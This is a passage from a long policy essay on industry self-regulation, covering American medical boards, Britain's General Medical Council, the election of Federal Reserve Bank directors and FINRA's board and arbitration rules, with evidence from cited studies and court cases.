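Independence from the state government had a large effect, equal to 23.5 per cent of the average rate. A fully independent board could discipline a doctor without consulting a state body such as the health department, but doctors still controlled it. This casts doubt on the idea that state supervision is the cure for self-regulation. Law and Hansen suggest that politicians who take doctors' campaign money may prefer lenient boards, and that doctors who care about their profession's reputation may be stricter if left alone.

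But independence mainly led to more restrictions on doctors' licences. It had no significant effect on how often boards took licences away, so it may have done little about the most dangerous doctors. The study also doesn't cover prices or competitors, and a board that is strict with bad dentists could still send threatening letters to competing teeth whiteners.

The result for non-doctors is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had no majority on any board in the study and held between 10 and 30 per cent of the seats on most. If boards decide by simple majority, raising the share of non-doctors from 10 to 30 per cent might change nothing, while raising it to 60 per cent might change a great deal. Law and Hansen believed that boards usually needed near unanimity, which would give a minority more power, but they had no data on this. An earlier study by Dolan and Urban, covering 1960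 to 1977, found that boards with more non-doctors did discipline more often.

The study also couldn't test the effect of nomination rights. Law and Hansen had access to information on how states selected members, but they didn't collect it because selection methods had not changed during the period. The study compared boards with their own past, so it couldn't measure the effect of selection methods that stayed the same.

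Outside pressure may have mattered more than membership or selection. By 1995 more than 80 per cent of doctors worked with managed care organisations, insurers that review doctors' decisions to control costs. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (2009), says this scrutiny gave the profession a selfish reason to watch its members more carefully. That explanation fits Stigler's theory, since the boards' behaviour changed when their incentives did. However, Law and Hansen found no significant link between discipline and the spread of managed care in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor people. They used Medicaid because they lacked figures for managed care as a whole, so their result neither supports nor refutes the explanation. *Directing Discipline* (Lillvis and McGrath, 2016) later used Law and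 Hansen's data to study pressure from state legislatures.

Counting punishments can't show whether boards punish the right people. Allensworth and Gallagher (2024), in *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, reviewed five years of decisions by Tennessee's medical board. In a high percentage of cases involving egregious misconduct, such as trading drugs for sex or selling forged prescriptions, the board let the doctor keep practising. Journalists in Georgia had earlier found that two thirds of the doctors whom the state's board disciplined for sexual misconduct stayed in practice.

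Allensworth and Gallagher blame inexperience as well as sympathy for colleagues. Board members are busy volunteers who know medicine but lack the expertise their role needs, because they have never had to run a hearing or choose a penalty. They get less guidance than a jury. The legal profession has even firmer control over its disciplinary bodies, yet a study by Cynthia Krom that Allensworth and Gallagher cite found that lawyers often received harsher punishments than doctors or accountants for misconduct in their work. If sympathy were the only problem, lawyers should be at least as lenient.

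Doctors hold a majority on sixty American medical boards, and doctors and other medical professionals together hold a majority on two more. Only Rhode Island's law creates a board without such a majority. There is therefore almost no American evidence on what happens when the profession loses control, and Britain is the best place to look for it.

### Britain stops electing its medical regulator

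The General Medical Council (GMC) registers doctors in the United Kingdom and can have them struck off. Its elected majority was originally meant to secure doctors' cooperation. When the GMC introduced an annual fee in 1970, many doctors refused to pay it to a body they had little say in choosing. An official inquiry followed, and the Medical Act 1978 gave elected doctors most of the seats. By the late 1990s they held 54 of 104. A reform in 2003 cut the council to 35 members, 19 of them elected.

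By then the GMC was in serious trouble over Harold Shipman, a family doctor in Greater Manchester. In 1976, after a court convicted him of forging prescriptions and other drug offences, the GMC had given him a warning and let him keep practising. In 2000 a jury convicted him of murdering fifteen patients, and a public inquiry led by the judge Janet Smith later identified 215 victims.

Smith's fifth report, published in December 2004, found that the GMC's culture had too often put doctors' interests ahead of patients' safety. She thought electing members encouraged doctors to see the GMC as their representative, which was already the job of their trade union, the British Medical Association. She recommended that elected doctors no longer have a majority.

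The government went further and ended the elections. Since 2009 every member of the council has been appointed, and half have been lay people. The appointed council had 24 members at first and has had 12 since 2013. Doctors still contribute their expertise, but they can't outvote the lay members, and no member has to please an electorate of doctors.

Complaints to the GMC roughly doubled between 2007 and 2012. Having an appointed council probably did not cause the increase, since most patients did not know how the council was chosen. Publicity about bad doctors or a greater willingness to complain could easily have caused it.

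Case outcomes look better in Britain than in Tennessee. Allensworth and Gallagher examined two years of British tribunal decisions and concluded that Britain was more appropriately harsh on doctors who committed major misconduct. They also compared two doctors. Katie McAllister lost her place on the British register after she supplied a friend with prescription drugs and the friend died from them. Michael LaPaglia went to federal prison for crimes that, in their view, the Tennessee board's leniency had made possible.

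Even if Britain is better at removing dangerous doctors, the end of elections may not be the reason. Council members had stopped hearing cases themselves around the time of Smith's report, so replacing them in 2009 did not directly change who judged doctors. In 2008 the GMC also began deciding disputed facts on the balance of probabilities instead of requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt. That alone should have made it easier to find doctors guilty. In 2012 a separate tribunal service took over the hearings. Its panels include lay people and follow published guidance on penalties, which American boards mostly lack.

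A comparison of Britain with Tennessee can't separate the effects of these changes or show what Britain's outcomes would have been under an elected council. Comparing British cases before and after 2009 would be better, but the new standard of proof took effect only months earlier. The appointed council may have helped indirectly, by choosing tougher policies or defending the tribunal's independence, but the figures don't show whether it did.

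Many doctors opposed losing their elected majority. They argued that lay people could not judge clinical work, and that doctors would not trust a regulator they paid for but could not vote for. The argument about expertise is fairly weak, since half the council are still doctors and tribunals can hear expert witnesses. The argument about trust is more serious, because a regulator relies on doctors to report dangerous colleagues and be honest about their own mistakes.

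That trust broke down badly in the case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician. In 2015 a jury convicted her of manslaughter over the death of a six-year-old boy at a hospital with serious staffing and computer problems. A tribunal suspended her for a year. The GMC thought this too lenient and persuaded the High Court to strike her off in January 2018. Thousands of doctors protested, and some said they would stop writing candidly about their errors in case the GMC used what they wrote against them. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension that August.

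Elected doctors might have been more reluctant to pursue her, which critics of self-regulation could see as a fault and her supporters as a merit. A government review of the affair recommended removing the GMC's right to appeal against its own tribunal's decisions, but did not recommend bringing back elections.

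## The Federal Reserve Banks and directors elected by banks

American banks, like North Carolina's dentists, elect most of the board of a body that oversees them, but the directors the banks elect are supposed to stay out of that oversight.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, consists of a Board of Governors in Washington, whose members the president appoints, and twelve regional Reserve Banks. Reserve Bank staff lend to the banks in their regions and examine many of them. Every nationally chartered bank must join its regional Reserve Bank, and state-chartered banks may choose to. These member banks elect six of their Reserve Bank's nine directors.

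### Who chooses the nine directors

The Federal Reserve's *Overview* sets out three classes of three directors each.

| Class | Who chooses them | Whom they represent | Ties to banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Member banks | Member banks | May work for a bank |
| B | Member banks | The public | May not work for a bank or sit on its board, but may own bank shares |
| C | Board of Governors | The public | May not work for a bank, sit on its board or own bank shares |

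Class B is unusual because member banks elect its directors to represent the public. The Board of Governors chooses each Reserve Bank's chair from the Class C directors.

Small, medium and large banks vote in separate groups, and each group elects one Class A and one Class B director, so the biggest banks can't elect all six directors. The Kansas City Fed, for example, has a Class A director who runs a savings bank in Greybull, Wyoming. The region's Group 3 banks elected him to a term starting in January 2026.

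Most of these elections have only one candidate, even though direct election should be the strongest form of industry control. Adams (2017) collected voting papers from elections between 1990 and 2009 for *Good News for Some Banks*. More than one candidate stood for 47 of 149 Class A seats and only 12 of 150 Class B seats.

Accounts differ on who effectively chooses the elected directors. *Federal Reserve Bank Governance* (2011), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress, found that the Reserve Banks usually identify and vet candidates. The member banks then tend to elect those candidates, often on a low turnout. Adams prefers an explanation from 1937, that local banking associations agree on a candidate beforehand and discourage rivals. She found that 48 per cent of Class A nominees' biographies mentioned a leading post in a banking association.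 This is consistent with that explanation, but bankers prominent enough to be nominated would probably have held such posts anyway.

Both accounts may be true in different regions. When a Reserve Bank recruits its own directors, a regulator is choosing its overseers, whereas an association that recruits them is doing something close to submitting a binding list with one name.

### What directors may decide

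Directors approve their Reserve Bank's budget, oversee its audits and report on the local economy. Every two weeks they vote on the discount rate, the interest rate that banks pay to borrow from the Reserve Bank. A Class A director votes on the interest rate their own bank would pay on such a loan. Federal law normally makes it a crime for directors to take part in matters that affect their own finances, but ethics regulations exempt this vote. The Board of Governors must approve the rate.

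According to the Federal Reserve's *Are the Reserve Banks' boards of directors involved in banking supervision matters?*, Reserve Banks may not give any director confidential supervisory information or consult one about examination ratings, enforcement actions or applications. Class A directors also have no part in choosing the officers who run supervision or setting their pay. When a firm with a tie to a director applies for approval, the Board of Governors decides instead of the Reserve Bank.

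Much of this wall is older than the financial crisis, but some of it dates from the embarrassment that followed.

### New York in 2008

In January 2008 Stephen Friedman, a former chairman of Goldman Sachs, became chairman of the New York Fed's board while still a director and shareholder of Goldman. The rules allowed this because Goldman was an investment bank, which the Federal Reserve did not supervise. In September, during the financial crisis, Goldman became a bank holding company, which the Federal Reserve does supervise, and Friedman immediately became ineligible for his seat.

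The New York Fed asked the Board of Governors to waive the rule, without consulting its full board of directors. That board already had one vacancy, and the bank soon looked likely to lose its president to the Treasury as well. While Friedman waited for an answer, he acquired more Goldman shares through an automatic purchase plan that neither the New York Fed nor the Board of Governors knew about. The Board of Governors granted the waiver in January 2009, and Friedman resigned in May.

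Friedman's case is hard to blame on the elections, because the Board of Governors had appointed him as a Class C director to represent the public.

Richard Fuld, the chief executive of Lehman Brothers, held a Class B seat, so he too represented the public. He resigned shortly before Lehman went bankrupt. General Electric's chief executive was also a Class B director. When the New York Fed designed an emergency programme for commercial paper, which is short-term company debt, it consulted General Electric, one of the largest issuers. Officials said they chose which firms to consult without regard to who sat on the board. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase was a Class A director, representing member banks. While he was on the board, his bank borrowed from the emergency programmes and processed transactions for them.

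GAO found that at least 18 current and former directors of nine Reserve Banks, 15 of them Class A, had ties to institutions that used the programmes. Its investigators read three years of minutes from all twelve boards, interviewed directors of every class at each Reserve Bank and surveyed all 105 directors who served throughout 2010. They found no evidence that the boards had helped create the programmes, set their terms or approve borrowers. The boards seemed to have discussed each programme only after its public announcement, and directors' firms borrowed on the same terms as other borrowers.

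This is good evidence that directors did not vote money to their own companies, but weaker evidence about their access to Reserve Bank staff, because minutes don't record telephone calls. Directors were free to talk to staff about their own banks, as long as they spoke as bankers. One former New York director, whose company was negotiating with the New York Fed over assets from the failed investment bank Bear Stearns, called several staff members he knew to clear up what he thought was a misunderstanding. The New York Fed later began keeping a record of contacts with directors.

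### Who picks the president

Each Reserve Bank's president runs its supervisory staff and helps set national interest rates. Before 2010, all nine directors chose the president, subject to the Board of Governors' approval. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the crisis, barred the three Class A directors from taking part in the choice.

The change reduced banks' influence over the choice of president but did not end it. Banks had elected six of the nine directors who chose the president, and they now elect three of the six who do. Those three can no longer impose a candidate by voting together, but they can prevent anyone else from getting a majority. An earlier bill by Senator Christopher Dodd would have removed banks' power to choose any directors.

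GAO also considered having the Board of Governors in Washington appoint Class B directors. Several officials and academics objected that the governors would then choose two thirds of each Reserve Bank's directors. GAO doubted that the change would much affect who got the seats, because Reserve Bank officials already helped find and vet candidates.

### Do directors' banks gain anything?

If a seat on the board is valuable to a bank, the bank's share price should rise when one of its executives is elected. Adams tested this with listed companies. She used each company's past share prices to predict how its shares would have moved with the market from the day before the election to the day after. She counted any difference between the actual and predicted movement as the effect of the election.

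The shares returned about 1 per cent more than predicted on average across 104 Class A election dates, and slightly less than predicted across 58 Class B dates. The gain was larger for seats in New York and for elections during the crisis. She reports that Black and Dlugosz (2016) found the same 1 per cent gain for Class A with somewhat fuller data.

The timing of the price rise is a little odd. About two thirds of Class A elections had only one candidate, and ballots close fifteen days after the Reserve Bank circulates the names, so the result was usually clear two weeks before the price moved. Adams points out that the circulars went only to banks, so other investors might not have heard. That could explain a late rise, but it is hard to be sure that the election caused it.

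Winning a seat might also simply show that other bankers respect the director. Adams thinks this unlikely, because *Fortune* magazine's lists of admired companies did little to explain the price rises. But only about 1 per cent of all the Class A directors in her sample came from companies that had ranked near the top of those lists before the election, so the lists provide little evidence about the reputation of the rest.

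Her evidence from share trading is better. When executives report buying their own company's shares, other investors often take this as a sign that they know good news about the company. Adams compared the same person's purchases of the same company's shares while on and off a Reserve Bank board. In the three days from the report of a Class A director's purchase, the shares beat the return predicted from the market by 1.4 per cent if the director was on the board at the time, and by only 0.1 per cent if not. Purchases by Class B and C directors showed no such gain.

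Comparing the same people at different times answers the objection that Class A directors are just better investors, but it doesn't fully rule out the effect of the financial crisis. Adams did not control for the year in these comparisons, and a banker who served in 2008 may have bought shares when any banker's purchase would have reassured the market. Investors may also have assumed that a Fed director had private information when he didn't.

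The minutes of 263 New York Fed meetings between 2007 and mid-2013 make the assumption more plausible. Class A directors were more likely to attend when the agenda included a report on the financial sector, while these reports made no difference to Class B attendance. A banker could learn a good deal from such a report without seeing any examination files.

### Are supervisors easier on them?

The information a director receives is a benefit, and an unfair one if the director trades on it, but it isn't capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition unless it also shifts regulation towards the banks' interests. Gentler supervision of the banks would be much closer to capture.

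Adams collected the formal enforcement actions that the Federal Reserve published between 1989 and 2009 and matched them to member banks and holding companies. She compared each bank with itself over time. A bank was less likely to receive a severe action, such as an order to stop an unsafe practice, while one of its people sat on a Reserve Bank board.

The way the Federal Reserve screens and removes directors could produce the same pattern without favouritism. GAO reports that the Board of Governors encourages directors from troubled institutions to resign, and may remove them if they don't. Reserve Banks also check the finances of a candidate's company before the election. If a director leaves when their bank gets into trouble, and the severe order arrives six months later, the bank's record during the director's term will look clean even if supervisors treated all banks alike. Comparing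 a bank with itself over time doesn't remove this problem, because the bank's condition changes.

Because board service isn't random, Adams also tried an indirect method. Regions with more holding companies should have more competition for Class A seats and faster turnover in them. She used the number of holding companies to predict which banks had previously held a seat, then related that prediction to enforcement. Enforcement actions became more common after a bank had held a seat, but most of the increase was in milder ones, such as fines. She suggests that the banks may have taken more risks because they expected leniency, and then received it. However, this test covers the years after a directorship ended, so it can't confirm that supervisors were lenient with sitting directors. It also assumes that the number of holding companies in a region affects a bank's enforcement record only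 through the board seats, which is hard to check.

When a bank's assets become riskier, it should rely less on borrowed money so that its shareholders can absorb the losses. In *Is the Fox Guarding the Henhouse?*, Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2019) found that this adjustment was weaker at banks with connections to the Federal Reserve. These banks also shifted more risk onto the public safety net, which includes deposit insurance. This lets shareholders keep the profits from a successful gamble while others bear part of the loss from a failed one.

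This is the hardest result to reconcile with the idea that the system merely selects better banks, since a well-run bank has no obvious reason to rely more on the safety net. But the result isn't specific to elected directors, because Lim and colleagues counted a bank as connected if anyone on its board was serving, or had ever served, as a Reserve Bank director or on one of the Federal Reserve's advisory councils. Nearly 30 per cent of American banks qualified. Bankers who like risk may also be keener to get to know their regulator, in which case their appetite for risk would explain the connection.

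Together, the studies make a fairly good case that Class A directors gain useful information. Adams reaches a similar conclusion, describing the supervisory benefits only as possible. Selection could explain much of her enforcement result but does not easily explain the risk-shifting. Favourable supervisory treatment could explain both, but it has not been proved in either case.

### Does supervision answer to Washington?

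The Federal Reserve argues that directors cannot be lenient with banks because they are outside the chain of command for supervision. The Board of Governors is responsible for supervision and delegates examinations to Reserve Bank staff, who report to the Board through their bank's president.

The formal part of this defence is well supported. American Banker's *GAO Fears Conflicts of Interest at Fed* reported that GAO found no instance of a director taking part in a supervisory matter about an institution he was affiliated with.

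But officials in Washington rely on what the examiners tell them, and the examiners work for the Reserve Bank. The Bank's president owes the job partly to its directors. All the presidents serve five-year terms, and each board spent months assessing its own president before the latest reappointments, which the Federal Reserve (2025) announced in December 2025. GAO noted in 2011 that directors also helped set the president's salary. A president who wanted to please the board could hire cautious examiners, or let it be known that he disliked quarrels, without needing instructions about any particular bank.

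No one has shown that a president did this to help a director's bank. Complaints about weak supervision have continued since Dodd-Frank, but they don't all implicate the directors. The U.S. Senate's 2014 *Senate Hearing 113-570* records a complaint that the New York Fed was back to business as usual, and cites former employees' reports about its examination teams. Examiners who deal with the same bankers every week can come to share their views without any influence from the directors, as Kwak's account of cultural capture would predict.

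The 2010 reform changed the directors' powers but not their elections, which would make it a better test if it had not applied to all twelve Reserve Banks at once. There is no unaffected Reserve Bank for comparison, and the same law rewrote much of banking regulation. Adams's enforcement records also stop in 2009, so any leniency she detected happened under the older, weaker restrictions, and supervisors may treat directors' banks differently now.

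### What the wall can and can't keep out

The Reserve Banks seem to have managed to keep directors from voting on their own firms. Separating elected directors from the people who make the decisions is harder. Dodd-Frank barred Class A directors from choosing the president, and later rules barred them from choosing the senior supervisors, but the banks still elect half of the directors who choose the president.

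Restrictions that depend on how a director got the seat also miss some of the worst conflicts. Friedman's conflict came from his Goldman shares and would have been the same whether the banks had elected him or the Board of Governors had appointed him. After his case, the Board of Governors required Class B and C directors whose holdings unexpectedly break the rules to sell them or resign within 60 days, and to stay out of all board business in the meantime.

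The rules separating directors from supervision can't easily keep directors from getting information, because exchanging it is one of the main reasons for having bankers on the board. The Reserve Banks want to hear early if credit is becoming scarce in Wyoming, and a banker who discusses the economy with central bank officials will learn something in return. Banning directors from trading while in office, or promptly publishing the reports they hear, would address this advantage more directly than another rule about supervision.

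The Federal Reserve can keep its directors away from supervision because they still have budgets, audits and interest rates to work on. The Lift Safety Board does almost nothing except regulate lifts, so Margaret Pell would have almost no work left if she had to stay out of every supervisory matter, as a Reserve Bank director does. Excluding her only from decisions about her own company's lifts would still let her vote on her competitors' lifts.

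## FINRA and its mix of industry and public governors

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American brokerage firms and does little else, so it can't keep its industry members out of regulation by giving them other work. Instead, it lets them serve as governors alongside a slightly larger number of public members. Some proposals for regulating AI use FINRA as a model.

FINRA is a private, not-for-profit self-regulatory organisation. A firm that wants to sell securities to the American public generally has to join it, pay its fees and obey its rules. FINRA inspects its member firms, fines them and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for securities markets, oversees FINRA.

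### Who fills the seats

FINRA's *By-Laws of the Corporation* reserve ten board seats for the industry and one for the chief executive. The board decides the number of public governors, who must outnumber the industry governors. FINRA currently lists eleven public seats, for a total of 22.

| Governors | Seats | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| From small firms (1 to 150 registered persons) | 3 | Small firms |
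| From mid-size firms (151 to 499) | 1 | Mid-size firms |
| From large firms (500 or more) | 3 | Large firms |
| From a firm trading on the New York Stock Exchange floor | 1 | The board |
| From an independent financial planning firm or an insurer's affiliate | 1 | The board |
| From an investment company or its affiliate | 1 | The board |
| Public | 11 | The board |
| Chief executive | 1 | The board |

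Registered persons are people at a firm whom FINRA has cleared to deal in securities. Firms vote separately by size, as member banks do in Reserve Bank elections.

A Nominating Committee proposes someone for every seat except the chief executive's. The board picks the committee from its own governors each year, and at least half of the committee's members must be public governors. For the seven elected seats, a candidate the committee did not nominate can get onto the ballot with signatures from 3 per cent of the firms entitled to vote, and the committee may then campaign for its own candidate. The public seats have no equivalent petition process.

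The industry therefore helps choose the public governors too. Industry governors can make up half of the committee that nominates public governors and nearly half of the board that appoints them. No outside official appoints anyone to FINRA's board, whereas officials in Washington choose the Class C directors at the Reserve Banks.

The SEC controls what FINRA does more than who runs it. FINRA generally needs the SEC's approval to change its rules, including the by-laws that set the makeup of its board. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative and overturn penalties FINRA imposes. It can remove a governor for wilful misconduct, but not merely because it thinks the governor is too friendly to brokers. The Securities Exchange Act requires FINRA to give its members fair representation in choosing its directors, and to have at least one director who represents investors and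 has no tie to a broker.

### The Nasdaq scandal and the 2007 merger

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. Dealers made money from the gap between their buying and selling prices, which they quoted in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths. Sticking to even eighths kept the gap at a quarter of a dollar or more. Within days of newspapers reporting this, dealers in several of the largest stocks started using odd eighths.

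The NASD asked a committee led by Warren Rudman, a former senator, to review how it was run. In 1995 the committee recommended separating the regulation of brokers from the running of the market, and giving the public more seats. The SEC was much harsher in its August 1996 report. It found that the NASD had failed to properly investigate the dealers' pricing and that the dealers had too much influence over the NASD. The NASD had also been suspiciously energetic in pursuing firms whose fast automated orders cost the dealers money.

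The NASD was soft on the dealers' pricing and hard on their rivals, as Stigler would have predicted. It accepted a censure without admitting the findings. It promised to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board, and to spend another $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. It also moved regulation into a subsidiary, NASD Regulation, which dates from 1996 according to the SEC (2011).

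It's hard to tell how much the new public seats helped clean up the market, because too much else changed. The NASD got a new structure and a bigger enforcement budget. The Justice Department brought a case against 24 dealers, and investors won a settlement of about $1 billion from the industry. In 1997 the SEC made dealers display customers' orders that beat their own prices. Any of these changes could have narrowed the gap even if no public governors had been added.

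In 2007 the NASD took over the regulation of brokerage firms from the New York Stock Exchange and became FINRA. Until then, each member firm had one vote for every elected seat, so the small firms, which were far more numerous, could outvote the large ones. After the merger, firms could vote only for the seats reserved for their size. This solved a problem with Barberà and Coelho's voting rules, which let a majority of proposers take every place, but many small firms saw the change as a loss of power.

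The merged organisation's first board had 23 seats, eleven of them for public governors, according to FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*. The NASD's old board chose five of the public governors, the exchange's parent company chose five, and the two chose the last one together. The merging regulators, one of which was part of a company that made its money from trading, therefore picked everyone who was to represent the public. After three years, the board began to appoint its own public governors.

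### Choosing an arbitrator

A customer who thinks her broker cheated her usually can't sue, because virtually every brokerage contract requires disputes to go to arbitration, which FINRA runs. Firms and customers both help choose the arbitrators. Choosing arbitrators differs from choosing governors, but it has produced much better measurements of what a firm gains from helping to choose who judges it.

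Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, describe the procedure. A claim of more than $100,000 normally goes to three arbitrators. For each of the three places, a computer draws ten names at random from the relevant part of FINRA's roster, which has more than 7,000 people on it. The firm and the customer may each strike out four names, and they rank the rest. FINRA adds the two rankings together and appoints the person with the best combined rank. (Since 2017 the list of public arbitrators has had fifteen names, and each side has had six strikes.)

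The two sides have the same rights, but they may not know the same amount about the ten arbitrators. Suppose the arbitrators are numbered from 1, the stingiest, to 10, the most generous. If both sides know this, the firm strikes 7 to 10, the customer strikes 1 to 4, and the case goes to number 5 or 6. Now suppose the customer knows nothing about any of them and strikes four at random. The firm still strikes 7 to 10, so the arbitrator must come from the first six. If each of those six is equally likely to get the case, the average is 3.5 instead of 5.5, and the firm's rankings will lower it further.

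Brokerage firms go through arbitration again and again, and many reportedly keep private lists of arbitrators to strike. Most customers do it once.

Egan and colleagues tested whether this matters, using 4,699 customer disputes from 1998 to 2019. They estimated how generous each arbitrator was by comparing awards in cases with similar allegations, products, places and dates. Knowing the arbitrator's identity raised the share of the variation in awards that they could explain from 19 to 55 per cent. Part of that increase was noise, because the figure still reached 37 per cent when they shuffled the arbitrators among the cases at random. After correcting for this, they found that an arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded customers 14 percentage points less of what they asked for, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

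For 536 cases, the data also included the list of names that both sides received. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50 per cent more likely to get the case than those who gave above-average ones. The lists were random and the comparison was between arbitrators on the same list, so differences between cases can't easily explain this difference in selection.

A change in the rules in 2007 makes it less likely that both sides simply preferred more skilful arbitrators who happened to be stingy. Before then, each side could strike as many names as it liked, and the new limit of four cut the estimated effect of the firms' advantage by more than half. Customers with lawyers who specialised in these cases also got more generous arbitrators than customers who represented themselves, by about 8 percentage points. That comparison is weaker evidence, since people who find a specialist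 lawyer may differ in other ways, but it fits the idea that the advantage comes from knowledge.

The firms also gain in a way that comparing the names on a list can't reveal. FINRA pays arbitrators only for the cases they hear, at $300 a hearing. An arbitrator who wants more work has to avoid being struck, and only the firms know whom to strike. So every arbitrator has a reason to be a bit less generous to customers than the others, and the whole roster shifts towards the industry. An excellent lawyer can still pick the best name on the list for a customer, but can't undo that shift.

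Egan and colleagues estimated the size of this drift with a model in which arbitrators weigh their fees against their own sense of a fair award. In the model, taking the choice of arbitrators away from both sides would raise the average award from 53 to 61 per cent of the amount claimed, or by about $60,000. Roughly 60 per cent of the gain comes from ending the firms' skilful striking of arbitrators and 40 per cent from ending the drift. The $60,000 figure depends on a few very large claims. On the median claim, 8 percentage points would be about $19,000.

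I would trust the direction of these results more than the exact numbers.

Nobody can observe what an arbitrator privately thinks is fair, so the model estimates it partly from a rise in awards of about 5 percentage points after the 2007 change. The financial crisis came at almost the same time and may have contributed to that rise. Arbitrators' honest opinions may also be wrong, and about 40 per cent of arbitrators have worked in the securities industry.

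In the model, some reforms that sound good for customers would reduce their awards. Raising the number of strikes from four to six, with the list still at ten names, would lower the average award by 6 percentage points, because firms would use the extra strikes well and customers wouldn't. Doubling arbitrators' pay would also lower it by 6 points, because arbitrators would have more reason to compete for each case. Lengthening the list from ten names to fifteen would raise it by 3.7 points. FINRA's 2017 reform combined more strikes with a longer list of public arbitrators, and the estimated net effect was a loss of 0.7 points for customers.

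If customers knew as much as firms, letting both sides strike more arbitrators would pull awards towards the middle, as reformers hope. Earlier studies of disputes between unions and employers, who both know the arbitrators, found little difference between arbitrators. This supports Ayres and Braithwaite's condition that a third party needs its own information. Giving a consumer group the same right to veto nominees as the industry would achieve little if only the industry knew the nominees.

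None of this proves that FINRA's industry governors rigged the procedure. The American Arbitration Association and JAMS, two large arbitration providers that handle many other kinds of dispute, choose arbitrators similarly. FINRA's limit on strikes also helped customers. A board of only public governors might well have adopted the same rules and thought them fair because they treat both sides alike.

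### How public are the public governors?

The balance on FINRA's board depends on how its by-laws define a public governor. A public governor must have no material business relationship with a broker or a self-regulatory organisation, and must not have worked for or controlled a broker within the past year. Someone who ran a brokerage for thirty years can therefore qualify about a year after leaving it. FINRA is stricter about arbitrators. According to Egan and colleagues, since 2015 it has not classed anyone with any experience in the financial industry as a public arbitrator.

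The Public Investors Advocate Bar Association (PIABA), whose members represent customers against brokers, thinks many public governors are public in name only. PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review* found that many current and recently departed public governors had joined the board after long careers in the securities industry. Some were academics or former regulators, but few were known mainly as advocates for investors. PIABA's members make their living from claims against brokers, so they have their own reasons to want a different board, but anyone can check the governors' careers.

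FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, defended the mix in general terms in a statement (FINRA, 2023). He said that the board combined perspectives and expertise from inside and outside the industry, and that this was one of the strengths of self-regulation. That is a reasonable case for having both kinds of governor, but it doesn't address PIABA's complaint that the two kinds are too much alike.

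The vote count makes the complaint more serious. With all 22 governors present, a stricter rule needs twelve votes. If the ten industry governors oppose it and the chief executive supports it, all eleven public governors must vote for it. If one of them votes with the industry, the result is a tie and the rule fails. To loosen a rule, the industry governors would need two public governors to join them.

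A board meeting is valid if a majority of the governors attend, including at least half of the public governors. Industry governors can therefore be the majority at a meeting, for example if all ten of them attend but only six public governors do. Applying Allensworth's proposal for licensing boards would close this gap by forbidding such a meeting.

Without changing its by-laws, the board could make its majority less vulnerable to defections. The by-laws allow up to 25 governors. If fourteen were public and the chief executive voted with them, three of that group would have to defect to defeat a rule that the industry opposed. The board could also lengthen the one-year gap between working for a broker and becoming a public governor. That would exclude some people who know the business well, but ten governors already bring that knowledge, and an eleventh would probably add little.

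FINRA's recent appointments suggest that it looks for expertise first. One group of four new governors announced by FINRA included Dan Gallagher of the brokerage Robinhood, a former SEC commissioner, and Heather Traeger, the top lawyer at a pension fund for Texas teachers. Traeger had worked at the SEC and chaired the FINRA council that hears disciplinary appeals. A pension fund is an investor, and its lawyer may be an excellent check on brokers, but the fund's problems are very different from those of a retired teacher with a dishonest adviser.

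The industry also holds the chair. Member firms re-elected Scott Curtis in July 2026, and he remains chair, according to FINRA. This is less alarming than Margaret Pell's control of the lift board's agenda, because FINRA's chief executive can also put items on the agenda.

### What the courts allow a private regulator to do

FINRA's critics in court are mostly brokers, who say it has too much power over them. Alpine Securities, a firm in Salt Lake City, has brought the most important case. In March 2022, a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged them unfair prices. The panel expelled the firm and ordered it to pay back more than $2.3 million. Alpine appealed within FINRA, and in October 2022 it also sued. In April 2023, with the appeal still pending, FINRA began a faster proceeding to expel the firm immediately. FINRA said Alpine had violated a cease-and-desist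 order more than 35,000 times and charged customers over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

Alpine made two alternative arguments against FINRA. If FINRA is private, Congress may not let it use government power unless a public agency keeps control of it. If FINRA is part of the government, the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint its senior officials. The second argument applies directly to the nomination rule, because brokers can't elect officers of the United States.

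In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave Alpine a narrow victory. Two of the three judges held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, they treated expulsion differently from other punishments because a firm that can't trade has to close, and winning before the SEC later won't bring it back. The court did not decide whether the Appointments Clause applied. Judge Justin Walker, who dissented in part, would have stopped the whole proceeding.

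The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on 2 June 2025, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). The same day, FINRA proposed rules giving firms time to go to the SEC. An expulsion in a fast-track case now takes effect only after SEC review.

The larger questions went back to trial judge Beryl Howell, who dismissed Alpine's case in April 2026. She held that FINRA is private and subordinate to the SEC, which can change FINRA's rules and review its punishments. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* quotes her decision: "No FINRA employee or board member is an officer of the United States." She did not rule on whether Alpine was entitled to a jury, because that claim belonged in an appeals court. Alpine said it would appeal.

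Other challenges are under way. In March 2026 a federal judge in North Carolina dismissed a suit by Frank Black, a broker whom FINRA had fined and barred for life. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC, Finra Sidestep Broker Challenge as Judge Defers to 4th Cir* (2026), the judge had no jurisdiction and left the case to the appeals court already handling it. The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether FINRA's structure is lawful. Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents Black, claims in *Court agrees FINRA is unconstitutional but dismisses case on timing* (2026) that the judge accepted every substantive point.

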